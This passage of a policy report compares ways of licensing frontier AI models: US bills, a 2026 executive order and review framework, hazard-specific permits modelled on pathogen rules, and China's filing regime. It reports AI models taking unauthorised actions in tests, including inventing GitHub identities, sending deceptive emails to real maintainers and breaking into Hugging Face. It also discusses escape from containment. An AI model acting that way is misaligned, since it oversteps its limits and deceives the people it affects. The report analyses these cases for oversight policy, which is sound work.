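According to Biometric Update, the bill requires developers to comply with the testing programme but does not require their models to pass. A developer that handed over everything required could apparently still release a model that had done badly. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) observes that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers as such, but considers it regulation in practice because it requires developers to provide information and sets a penalty. It expects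 the scheme to grow into active regulation, and notes that the bill provides no new money.

The duty to take part seems to depend on a model's size rather than its release. If so, the department could have demanded access to OpenAI's prototype, provided the prototype was above the threshold and the department knew it existed. The bill would therefore give officials more access to models than a release licence would, but less power to refuse them.

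It is also rigid. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered models, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which normally has to pass both chambers and go to the President. Congress would have to act repeatedly to keep up with more efficient algorithms.

The subject revived in 2026, when OpenAI began its release of GPT-5.6 with a preview for a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Officials had influenced a release without any published criteria, deadline or right of appeal, all of which a licensing law would at least provide.

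After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of security incidents, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. By September he and Bernie Sanders had moved on to their proposed ban on superintelligence. Mandatory testing is a form of licensing only if the law forbids releasing a model that fails.

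### What drug approval can teach

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drug approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They see two advantages in drug-style approval. Companies test their products more thoroughly, because the regulator demands more evidence than they would gather on their own. Companies also have a reason to behave well, since their future profits depend on approval of their next products. *Certified Safe* draws on this analysis throughout.

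The second advantage should carry over to AI because a leading model is out of date within about a year. It is weaker in aviation because manufacturers seldom need approval for a completely new aircraft type. *Certified Safe* suggests this as a possible reason Boeing was willing to mislead regulators over the 737 MAX.

Carpenter and Ezell's main doubt is whether regulators could get good enough evidence about AI. Approval works best with "large samples and well-defined risks", and those conditions do not hold for AI. A drug trial can include thousands of patients, so statisticians can estimate how many future patients will have heart trouble. Testers can ask a model a million questions, but those questions are not a random sample of what a determined attacker will ask.

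Critics of licensing argue that officials cannot certify a model as safe if nobody agrees on what would show that it is safe. The FAA can require that a rocket launch cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties, but nobody can calculate such a figure for a language model. Neel Guha and his co-authors, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, point out that a licensing authority often has to write its criteria for granting and revoking licences in advance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that harm depends on context that a test of the model leaves out. For example, a persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, and its text alone may not reveal which.

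One reply is that approval can begin with a few crude tests. The 1938 drug law required evidence that a drug was safe, but evidence that it worked was not required until 1962. Even a simple toxicity test would have kept Massengill's product off the market. Similarly, officials could refuse a model that guides a novice through making a known biological weapon, without settling what safety means in general. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has little force here, since the danger of helping with weapons depends much less on context. Passing these tests would not justify calling a model safe. An accurate certificate would list the dangers that officials had tested for and leave the rest to monitoring. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho, one of Guha's co-authors, supports testing before release but wants the law to provide for reports of harm afterwards as well.

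### The cost of two errors

An authority can err by approving a dangerous model or blocking a safe one. *Certified Safe* asks for tests with high sensitivity, so that models which meet a requirement usually pass, and high specificity, so that models which do not meet it usually fail. With an imperfect test, raising the pass mark means approving fewer dangerous models but blocking more safe ones.

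Suppose the authority receives applications for 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. With a lenient pass mark, the test passes 90 percent of the safe models and fails 80 percent of the dangerous ones. With a strict mark, it passes only 60 percent of the safe models but fails 95 percent of the dangerous ones. Assume that blocking a safe model causes society a loss of 1 unit. The last three columns show the total loss if approving a dangerous model causes a loss of 5, 20 or 200 units.

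| Policy | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models approved (average) | Total at 5 | Total at 20 | Total at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Lenient pass mark | 9 | 2 | 19 | 49 | 409 |
| Strict pass mark | 36 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 46 | 136 |
| Refuse everything | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The strict mark blocks 27 more safe models than the lenient one and lets through 1.5 fewer dangerous ones. It is the better choice of the two if approving a dangerous model is more than 18 times as bad as refusing a safe one (27 ÷ 1.5). If it is more than 108 times as bad, refusing every model is best.

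A poor test can be worse than no test. If a test passed 70 percent of 90 safe models and failed only half of 10 dangerous ones, it would block 27 safe models and approve 5 dangerous ones. If blocking a safe model counts as a loss of 1 unit and approving a dangerous one as a loss of 5, the total loss would be 52 units, slightly more than the 50 from approving everything. If approving a dangerous model counts as a loss of 20, the total would be 127, well above the 90 from refusing everything. The test is better than both alternatives only if the loss from approving a dangerous model is between about 5.4 and 12.6 units. Better tests therefore help both sides of the debate, because without them the sensible choice is often between no licensing and a ban.

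Nobody knows the true figures, but some comparisons are possible. Blocking a safe model does less harm if customers can use a similar one, or if the developer can fix the problem and reapply in a month. Approving a dangerous model does more harm if the developer publishes the weights than if it offers only an API, so the pass mark for open weights should be higher.

### Staff, competition and open weights

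Even a good test needs people who can run it, and governments struggle to hire them. About 5 percent of Americans with AI doctorates work in government, according to a figure cited in *Certified Safe*. The FAA's aircraft certification service has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. An AI authority with a much smaller staff might accept companies' claims without checking them.

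But the authority would at first handle only a few applications a year, and it could bring in academics for particular projects. It could also charge applicants. Fees provided $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical-product safety in 2024. Dependence on fees may make an agency too friendly to the companies that pay them, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest limits on officials moving to jobs in the industry. The expertise objection is a stronger reason to build the authority before giving it a veto than to never build it.

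Licensing may also protect the companies that already lead the market. Guha and his co-authors warn that it could concentrate development in large organisations. Such concentration can occur even if nobody captures the agency, since companies that apply frequently tend to be approved faster and asked for less evidence. In *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that concentration is itself a security risk. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw can affect them all.

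*Certified Safe* replies that only very large projects would need approval and that subsidies could help newcomers, and it rates the problem as minor. That judgement depends on the compute threshold staying high. The paper cites a forecast in which the cost of training a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP falls from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2028. If officials lowered the threshold to keep covering such models, small companies would need licences too. Subsidies would then have to reach many more applicants, and the authority would need far more staff.

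Approval comes with conditions, such as monitoring users and withdrawing the model in an emergency, that a developer cannot meet once others have downloaded the model's weights. An authority that insisted on these conditions would in effect ban open-weight release. That would hurt researchers who need to examine models, and it could also hurt those defending against cyberattacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the company used its own open models to reconstruct the attack.

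A licensing law could instead hold open release to a stricter test that includes fine-tuning the model, as *Certified Safe* suggests. For a model whose risks remain uncertain, Anderljung and colleagues suggest limiting who receives the weights for perhaps 12 months while watching for problems. If no clear evidence of severe risk appeared, the authority could lift the limits. This would delay most open models without banning them. The authority would have to refuse open release of a model that can help someone build a weapon after a little retraining, and supporters of licensing should accept that as a drawback.

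### Delay, free speech and flight abroad

A late approval also harms the people the product would have helped. Drug trials can take a decade, and a model might be obsolete after a year of review. The delay could also reduce safety if attackers already had a similar model while defenders were waiting for theirs.

Approval can take less time. Officials can write the requirements while the model trains, and most experiments on a model take far less time than a trial on patients. Review also tends to speed up with practice. The FDA's median review time, for example, fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Eleven months would still be too slow for AI, so a statute should require a decision within weeks in ordinary cases. An authority could also allow early access for hospitals or security teams, as OpenAI's preview did when it gave selected partners GPT-5.6 before everyone else.

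In the United States, a licence requirement may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court rejected Maryland's film licensing system because it did not guarantee a prompt court decision. Publishing weights resembles publishing code, and a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. A developer could also argue that a model's answers are speech, and that an official who blocks the model suppresses all of them.

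The government's best answer would be that it regulates what a model can do, not the opinions it expresses. *Junger* gives this some support, because the court held that judges should also consider what the code can do. The answer is convincing for a test of whether a model can break into computers, but much less so for a test of misinformation or bias, which *Certified Safe* includes among the harms its requirements should address. An American licensing law would be safer in court if it covered only a short list of physical and cyber dangers, set firm deadlines and allowed quick judicial review. Requiring a licence to train a model is easier to defend than requiring one to publish it, because training is further from speech.

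Developers may also move to countries that require no licence, or lose to rivals there. *Certified Safe* treats the loss of American leadership as one of the most serious objections, because foreign governments could use a lead in AI for military purposes. A country that drove its developers away would lose jobs, tax revenue and the power to inspect those developers.

A release licence is harder to avoid by moving abroad than a development licence, because a country can require one from any company that sells there, wherever it is based. A development licence applies only where training takes place, so a company could train its model elsewhere and import it. Moving out of the United States would be expensive, since a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips, a large supply of electricity and specialist staff, and the US government already restricts exports of the best chips. To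 close the gap, a release licence could require proof that the developer trained the model under security equivalent to that required by a development licence, even if it did so abroad. No national licence can stop a foreign developer from publishing weights that anyone can download. Only an agreement between the main AI powers could address this.

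## Permits tied to a particular hazard

A developer needs a hazard-specific permit only once tests show that its model has an ability relevant to a named danger, usually biological, chemical or cyber harm. The permit covers only that danger, whereas an authority that licenses frontier models has to judge each one as a whole, even though most of what a model can do is harmless.

### One model through the procedure

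Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model, and the law lists biology, chemistry and cyberattacks as hazards.

1. **Screening.** The company runs a cheap set of questions on each hazard. The model does badly in chemistry, so that hazard drops out. It does well in virology and programming and goes on to a full test in both.
2. **Hazard test.** Testers switch off the model's refusals. They ask 200 volunteers with no training in biology to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that calls on the same skills as growing a dangerous virus. Half have only the internet, and 12 of them succeed. The other half also have the model, and 31 succeed. The legal limit is a gain of 10 percentage points, so at 19 points the company needs a permit for biology. In the cyber test, the model fails to break into a protected network and stays under the limit.
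3. **Conditions.** The authority lets the company sell the model to everyone with a filter on a short list of laboratory procedures. Vetted laboratories may use it without the filter. The company must guard the weights, keep logs of what the vetted users do and report any theft or misuse at once.
4. **Review.** Three months later the company trains the model further on programming and repeats the cyber test. This time the model gets into the network, so the company needs a second permit. A new interface in Portuguese would have required nothing.

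The numbers in the second step are imprecise. With groups of 100, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between 8 and 30 points, so the law must specify in whose favour to resolve the uncertainty.

The permit in this example covers a specific combination of model, function and user. This works only while the weights stay on the company's servers, because anyone who downloads them gets every function and can remove the filter. For an open release, the authority has to allow or refuse the whole model based on one hazard.

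### The rules for dangerous pathogens

The US Federal Select Agent Program is the established permit scheme of this kind. In 1995 a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and Congress responded by regulating transfers of such organisms. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession and use.

The US health and agriculture departments publish a list of several dozen pathogens and toxins and review it at least every two years. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, appoint an official responsible for compliance, and submit plans for security, safety and emergencies. The FBI checks each person who will have access, and inspectors visit the laboratory. A registration lasts at most three years. The laboratory needs approval for each transfer and separate approval for certain experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors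 use against it. It must report theft, loss or accidental release immediately. People and laboratories that are refused can ask for a review of the decision.

Officials can exclude a weakened strain from the rules, but the rules apply again if a scientist restores its virulence. This is a good precedent for regulating a model whose safeguards keep it below a limit until someone removes them through training.

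Other parts of the programme are harder to apply to AI models. A laboratory can identify a listed organism by its genes, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by inspecting a model's weights. Pathogens also multiply, but growing them takes skill and equipment, while anyone with a model file can copy it in minutes. Fewer than 300 organisations are registered with the programme, and almost nobody else has a use for anthrax, whereas a general-purpose model may have hundreds of millions of users, nearly all with ordinary reasons to want it.

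The programme also controls material much more than information. Scientists published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and anyone may read it, but a laboratory must register to hold the reconstructed virus. A model's help with a weapon is information, which the pathogen rules largely do not cover.

### The Senate proposals of 2024

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of AI limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. The proposal would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or meant for work in one of those fields. Developers would have reported large training runs, protected their models against theft and obtained a licence before release. The licence could have allowed full release of a low-risk model or limited a riskier one to certain uses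 or users.

The senators followed with a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, on 19 December 2024. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises its main parts as a safety review office, standards for security and adversarial testing, and a ban on deploying risky models. The official text on govinfo also includes oversight of rented computing power and certain chips.

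The senators named the hazards but still used size to decide which models to examine, so small biology models would have escaped.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, deals with one hazard, cyberattacks, and uses no compute threshold. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made government review compulsory and that a later one allowed 90 days for it. The signed text published by the White House sets out a less demanding process.

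1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, and the NSA's director decides.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer.
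4. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The partners are meant to repair their systems before attackers have an equally good tool. For the same purpose, the order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

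The order thus includes the test that a hazard-specific permit would require, but not the official consent. It gives officials no power to refuse a model or attach conditions, and it states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless notes how much institutional machinery the order creates for a voluntary scheme.

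OpenAI published its own plan on the day of the order. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), the company wanted a civilian body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to do the testing. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks, but it also exploits software flaws to gather intelligence, so it has its own reasons to want early access. The civilian centre is hardly ready to replace the NSA. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

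### How the framework has worked since August

Officials went through the finished framework with selected companies on 4 August and declined to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source and state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part and want to review models that are nearly ready for release.

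The developer's own employees also have limited access during those 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, connects this limit with internal use, a gap in many earlier proposals. The limit closes little of that gap, because a company may have used the model internally for months before submitting a nearly finished version. The company would never need to submit a research prototype like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

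Open models are outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who considers the framework the wrong tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. An unnamed source told Axios that it relies on companies that want the US government's goodwill, which China does not care about. That explains why the framework leaves out Chinese open models, but not why it leaves out American ones. Review before release matters most when an American company publishes its weights, because officials can do nothing useful afterwards. Nolan found that some companies that publish weights worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have official approval.

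The first confirmed review was of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. Sam Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). By then the secrecy had led to a suit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, along with criticism from the group Protect Democracy. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it restricted sharing them with foreign governments.

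Critics on both left and right say the arrangement is in effect a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it in June as an involuntary preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar view after August. Their best evidence is the export licence that the government imposed on two Anthropic models ten days after the order, which gave every other developer a reason to cooperate. One of the two, Fable, had already undergone government testing, and a source at Anthropic told Axios that officials had explicitly approved its release. A developer in this position bears the burden of a permit system but does not get its main benefit, which is a decision it can rely on.

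This also weakens the case for a secret threshold, which is tolerable only while developers are free to ignore it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests publishing a rough screen based on compute or capability and keeping the detailed tests classified. Developers would then know that a review was coming, while attackers would learn very little. Export controls on encryption worked this way for decades, with published key lengths and secret methods of assessment.

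A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would generally require government consent before developers release certain AI models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill, the American AI Security Act, which was introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

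This is the American measure closest to a hazard-specific permit. Release by default protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it suits closed models much better than published weights, because a developer can still withdraw a closed model. The duty to repeat the review may be the most contested part. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had asked the White House not to interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares versions of a model during its development.

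### Access graded by user

Companies already run something like the third step of the procedure, though no law requires it. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about a dozen founding partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, under the name Project Glasswing. It then added about 40 organisations, and by June the programme included 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The same post reports that members of a Discord group gained access to the model by guessing its web address, with the help of a contractor's access.

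OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gives users different levels of access to these capabilities depending on who they are.

| User | Treatment of cyber requests |
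|---|---|
| Flagged as potentially high-risk | Astra refuses a wider range of requests that could serve either attack or defence |
| Ordinary customer | Astra reviews code and repairs flaws, but will not write even a demonstration exploit |
| Vetted tester or organisation | Access to the stronger cyber abilities |

Access for biology and chemistry works in a similar way. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes plans to give vetted organisations versions of GPT-5.6 with fewer safeguards. For everyone else, a fast classifier scans each conversation for signs of biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In the two larger models, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a separate model determines whether to release it. Suspicious behaviour can lead to a review of the user's other conversations and then to a ban.

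These programmes grade users more finely than the pathogen rules do, and a company can change a user's access in seconds. But a laboratory that the select-agent authorities reject can find the criteria in published regulations and challenge the decision. A small security firm that OpenAI or Anthropic turns down has no comparable right, even if its competitors have access to the better tool.

Government involvement has not helped so far. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get access to the June preview of GPT-5.6 and that officials were approving them, in Altman's words, "customer by customer". The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. Nobody has shown that this has happened. A statute could prevent such favouritism simply by listing the grounds for refusal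 and giving rejected applicants a right of appeal.

### Biological models below the compute lines

Vetted access to chatbots does nothing about specialised models whose developers publish the weights. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, learns from DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so by the usual formula its training took

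6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about a forty-fifth of the American threshold and less than a quarter of the European one. It would have been well above the separate line of 10²³ for biological models in President Biden's revoked order.

In September 2025, Brian Hie's group at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, 16 of which produced working viruses. These viruses cannot infect people, and the team relied on a well-studied natural virus as a template and on a skilled laboratory. The result is evidence that such models can design a working virus, but much weaker evidence that they could help an amateur make a dangerous one.

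Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. James Black and colleagues tested that safeguard in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025). They trained the published model further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it regained part of the missing ability, including on related viruses that were not among the 110. Anyone with the weights, the sequences and modest computing power could attempt the same.

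The choice of training data may therefore be a better trigger for screening than compute. A developer knows before training whether it will use sequences from dangerous human viruses, and an inspector can check the data afterwards. A law could require the biology test for any model trained on such sequences, whatever its size, and exempt most models for crops, enzymes or human genes. The trigger would also have to apply to fine-tuning to cover people who retrain an open model.

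Biological hazards can also be controlled at the point of manufacture, because a design is harmless until someone makes it. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders against known threats. Microsoft researchers showed in *Science* in October 2025 that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After suppliers patched the software, it caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Screening therefore needs constant updates, but it also covers people who got their model from somewhere that doesn't require a permit.

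### Finding a flaw to fix it or to use it

Cyberattacks have no such physical step, and the harmful skill is almost the same as the useful one. Suppose a model reads a mail server's code and finds that a very long address would overrun the memory set aside for it. An engineer and an attacker would both test the flaw by sending the server such an address and seeing if it crashes. The engineer may then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control, to persuade the supplier that the repair is urgent. Their work differs only at the end, when the engineer changes the code and the attacker runs the exploit on somebody else's server.

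Releasing a fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old program with the new one, see what changed and attack anyone who has not installed the update.

OpenAI lets ordinary customers use its models to review and repair code, but not to write exploits. This stops unskilled attackers, who could not write an exploit themselves, and slows down skilled ones. Skilled attackers can still get most of what they need, because reviewing and repairing code reveals where the flaw is. Defenders outside the vetted group cannot use the models to prove that a flaw is serious by writing an exploit for it.

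A regulator might instead license models that find flaws well but attack badly. The gap between those skills may be real for a given model, but a permit system could not count on it for long. On 26 June, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Ten weeks later, the company released Astra, which can do both.

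For cyberattacks, a permit mostly controls timing. Defenders use the model first, and everyone else gets it once the worst flaws are fixed. The effect depends on the length of this head start. Suppose defenders with the model can fix half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. About 72 percent would remain after a two-week preview, like the one for GPT-5.6, and about 12 percent after 90 days. The 30 days in the June order come before the trusted partners get the model, so the order sets no minimum head start. An authority that wanted the head start to work would tie its end to progress in repairing critical systems, and set a final date so that slow suppliers could not delay a release indefinitely.

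### Where a permit can draw a line

A permit works best when few people have a lawful use for the ability and that use involves steps that ordinary work does not.

| Danger | Who else needs the ability | How well a permit separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | A few defence laboratories; pesticide and drug makers for some steps | Well for the final steps, less well for the early ones |
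| Radiological weapons | Nuclear safety and emergency specialists | Well, and controls on the material help |
| Dangerous pathogens | Vaccine and virus researchers | Fairly well for specific procedures, poorly for general virology |
| Cyberattacks | Everyone who maintains software | Poorly, except by giving defenders a head start |
| Fraud and manipulation | Advertisers, campaigners, teachers | Hardly at all |

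A filter on instructions for making nerve agents inconveniences almost nobody, and the few chemists who need such instructions already work under official supervision. A filter on virology obstructs more legitimate users, because a student, a vaccine designer and a would-be terrorist may ask the same questions about how a virus enters a cell. Permits should therefore apply to late, specific steps towards a weapon, such as making a virus spread more easily. Writing a fraudulent email involves no late step that distinguishes it from writing an honest one, so fraud has to be addressed through fraud law rather than permits.

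### Dangers outside the list

A list of hazards leaves out any that its drafters did not foresee or, as with loss of control, could not describe as somebody's misuse. Nolan reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations in tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models invented identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to the maintainers of real projects. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, but nobody had asked them to target real people or organisations.

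Vetting users does not help in this case, because the user was a government safety institute. A cyber permit would still have some effect, since a model needs hacking skills to break out of a secure system and the cyber test would detect those skills. The permit would have to apply to running such a model and set conditions for isolation and monitoring during tests. A model that escaped through persuasion alone might score too low on the cyber test to need a permit.

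Some lists now include loss of control in a narrow form. The White House Accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to announce a process for such controls by 31 December and to have minimum standards in place a month later. Auditors can look for unintended access in logs, so it is a more usable entry than "loss of control". However, the Accord is voluntary and the companies control the tests.

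A statute could require developers to report any new ability that might cause deaths or disable essential services, even if the hazard is not on the list. The authority could then add the hazard provisionally for a limited period, much as the US Commerce Department can place an unlisted item under temporary export control. Such additions should have to meet a strict test. If officials could add "misinformation" or "economic disruption" whenever they wished, almost every model would need a permit, and the scheme would become the general licence it was meant to replace.

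## Two authorisation regimes in operation

Since August 2023, China has required providers of many generative AI services to complete an official filing before opening them to the public. In June 2026 the United States improvised an export licence for two models made by one company, then withdrew it after 18 days. Licensing proposals can be compared with these two cases.

### Who must file in China

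China's Interim Measures for generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains. A public chatbot that can discuss any topic easily meets this condition. The same condition appeared earlier in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on synthetic media, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules by the law firm Han Kun.

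The regulated object is therefore a public service. A company that uses a model only in its own offices does not have to file it, however capable the model is.

1. The provider tests its service and writes up the results.
2. It applies to the internet regulator's office in its own province or city. Beijing's office takes enquiries and applications by telephone for four and a half hours each working day, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).
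3. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, completes the filing and publishes it.
4. Anyone who runs an app on the service must display the model's name and filing number.

*Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that companies must complete this filing before making a service available to the public, so the filing works as an authorisation.

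### What the security assessment tests

The test questions follow TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued as a technical document in February 2024 and later developed into a national standard. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content contrary to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The provider builds banks of questions, draws samples from them and compares the results with fixed pass marks.

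| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on the 31 risks | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 percent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5 percent refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent acceptable |

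Suppose a chatbot gives acceptable answers to 930 of the first 1,000 questions and refuses 290 of the 300 forbidden ones, passing both tests. If it also refuses 18 of the 300 ordinary questions, it fails the third test, because 6 percent is over the limit. The third test, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, stops providers from passing by making a model refuse everything sensitive.

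These tests are cheap and repeatable, and a company can run them before it applies. But they are better suited to harms that build up over many answers than to harms that a single answer could cause. A service can pass the first test with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for crude jokes but is far too many for working instructions for a nerve agent.

None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, although other entries on illegal content would cover some such answers. The tests examine a model's written answers to questions and do not measure what it can do as an agent with tools, so a model that refuses political questions could pass even if it can break into a company network.

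Censorship is part of the design of China's procedure. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) describes the duty to respect socialist values as part of Beijing's wider control of online information. In China, the state decides which answers are acceptable. Another government could copy the procedure with different questions, but it would first have to agree on what counts as an acceptable answer.

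### Apps, updates and new devices

The local office registers apps that directly call an already filed model, through an API or otherwise, and the national regulator does not file them separately, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A small firm thus avoids retesting a model it did not train. A firm that fine-tunes a filed model would presumably need its own filing, but the notice gives no threshold like the EU's one-third of compute.

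China's regime provides little record of model updates. Under TC260-003, a provider repeats its own assessment after an important update. The national regulator recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026, among more than 1,200 filed services, although Chinese developers replace their models far more often than this figure suggests.

etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) reports that Chinese officials reissued the network permits of several iPhone models on 29 September, adding three AI filing numbers. One is for Apple's own service, and the other two are for Alibaba's image model and its language model, Qwen. Qwen's number ends in 20230901, which looks like a date in September 2023. Alibaba has released several generations of Qwen since then, so the number seems to identify a service rather than a version. An inspector could not use it to find out which weights produced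 an answer, whereas a vehicle inspector can use a software identification number to identify a vehicle's software.

A new type of device, by contrast, can bring a company back to the regulator. Apple completed a filing for phones on 8 July, and in November Shanghai's regulator announced that the service was registered for tablets and laptops too. There may be a technical reason, since a laptop can run a larger model than a phone. Even so, it is odd that under a regime concerned with content, a new type of device leads to a new filing more readily than a new model does.

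### How many services, and how long they wait

| End of | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The early filing figures come from Cui (2025) in *China Daily*, and the 2025 figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. ABC Color cautions that the totals are not counts of models or companies. One company may file several services, and hundreds of apps may use the same model.

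In February 2026 Beijing's government said it had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Some applicants may wait much longer. Apple waited almost 13 months if the digits 20250616 in its filing number give the date of its application.

The regulator's notice for September and October lists completed filings but not how many applications were refused or withdrawn. Without those figures, the total of 1,245 is not enough to judge the regime's effect. If nearly every applicant eventually passes, the regime mostly makes companies adjust their filters before release, but if many give up, it may be keeping useful services off the market.

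Officials have published more about problems found after registration. In 2026 police inspected registered models and services across China and found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60 percent of the companies, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*. More than 200 services had not implemented the country's basic cybersecurity scheme. At one leading developer, suppliers recruited and trained data labellers without the developer's knowledge or supervision.

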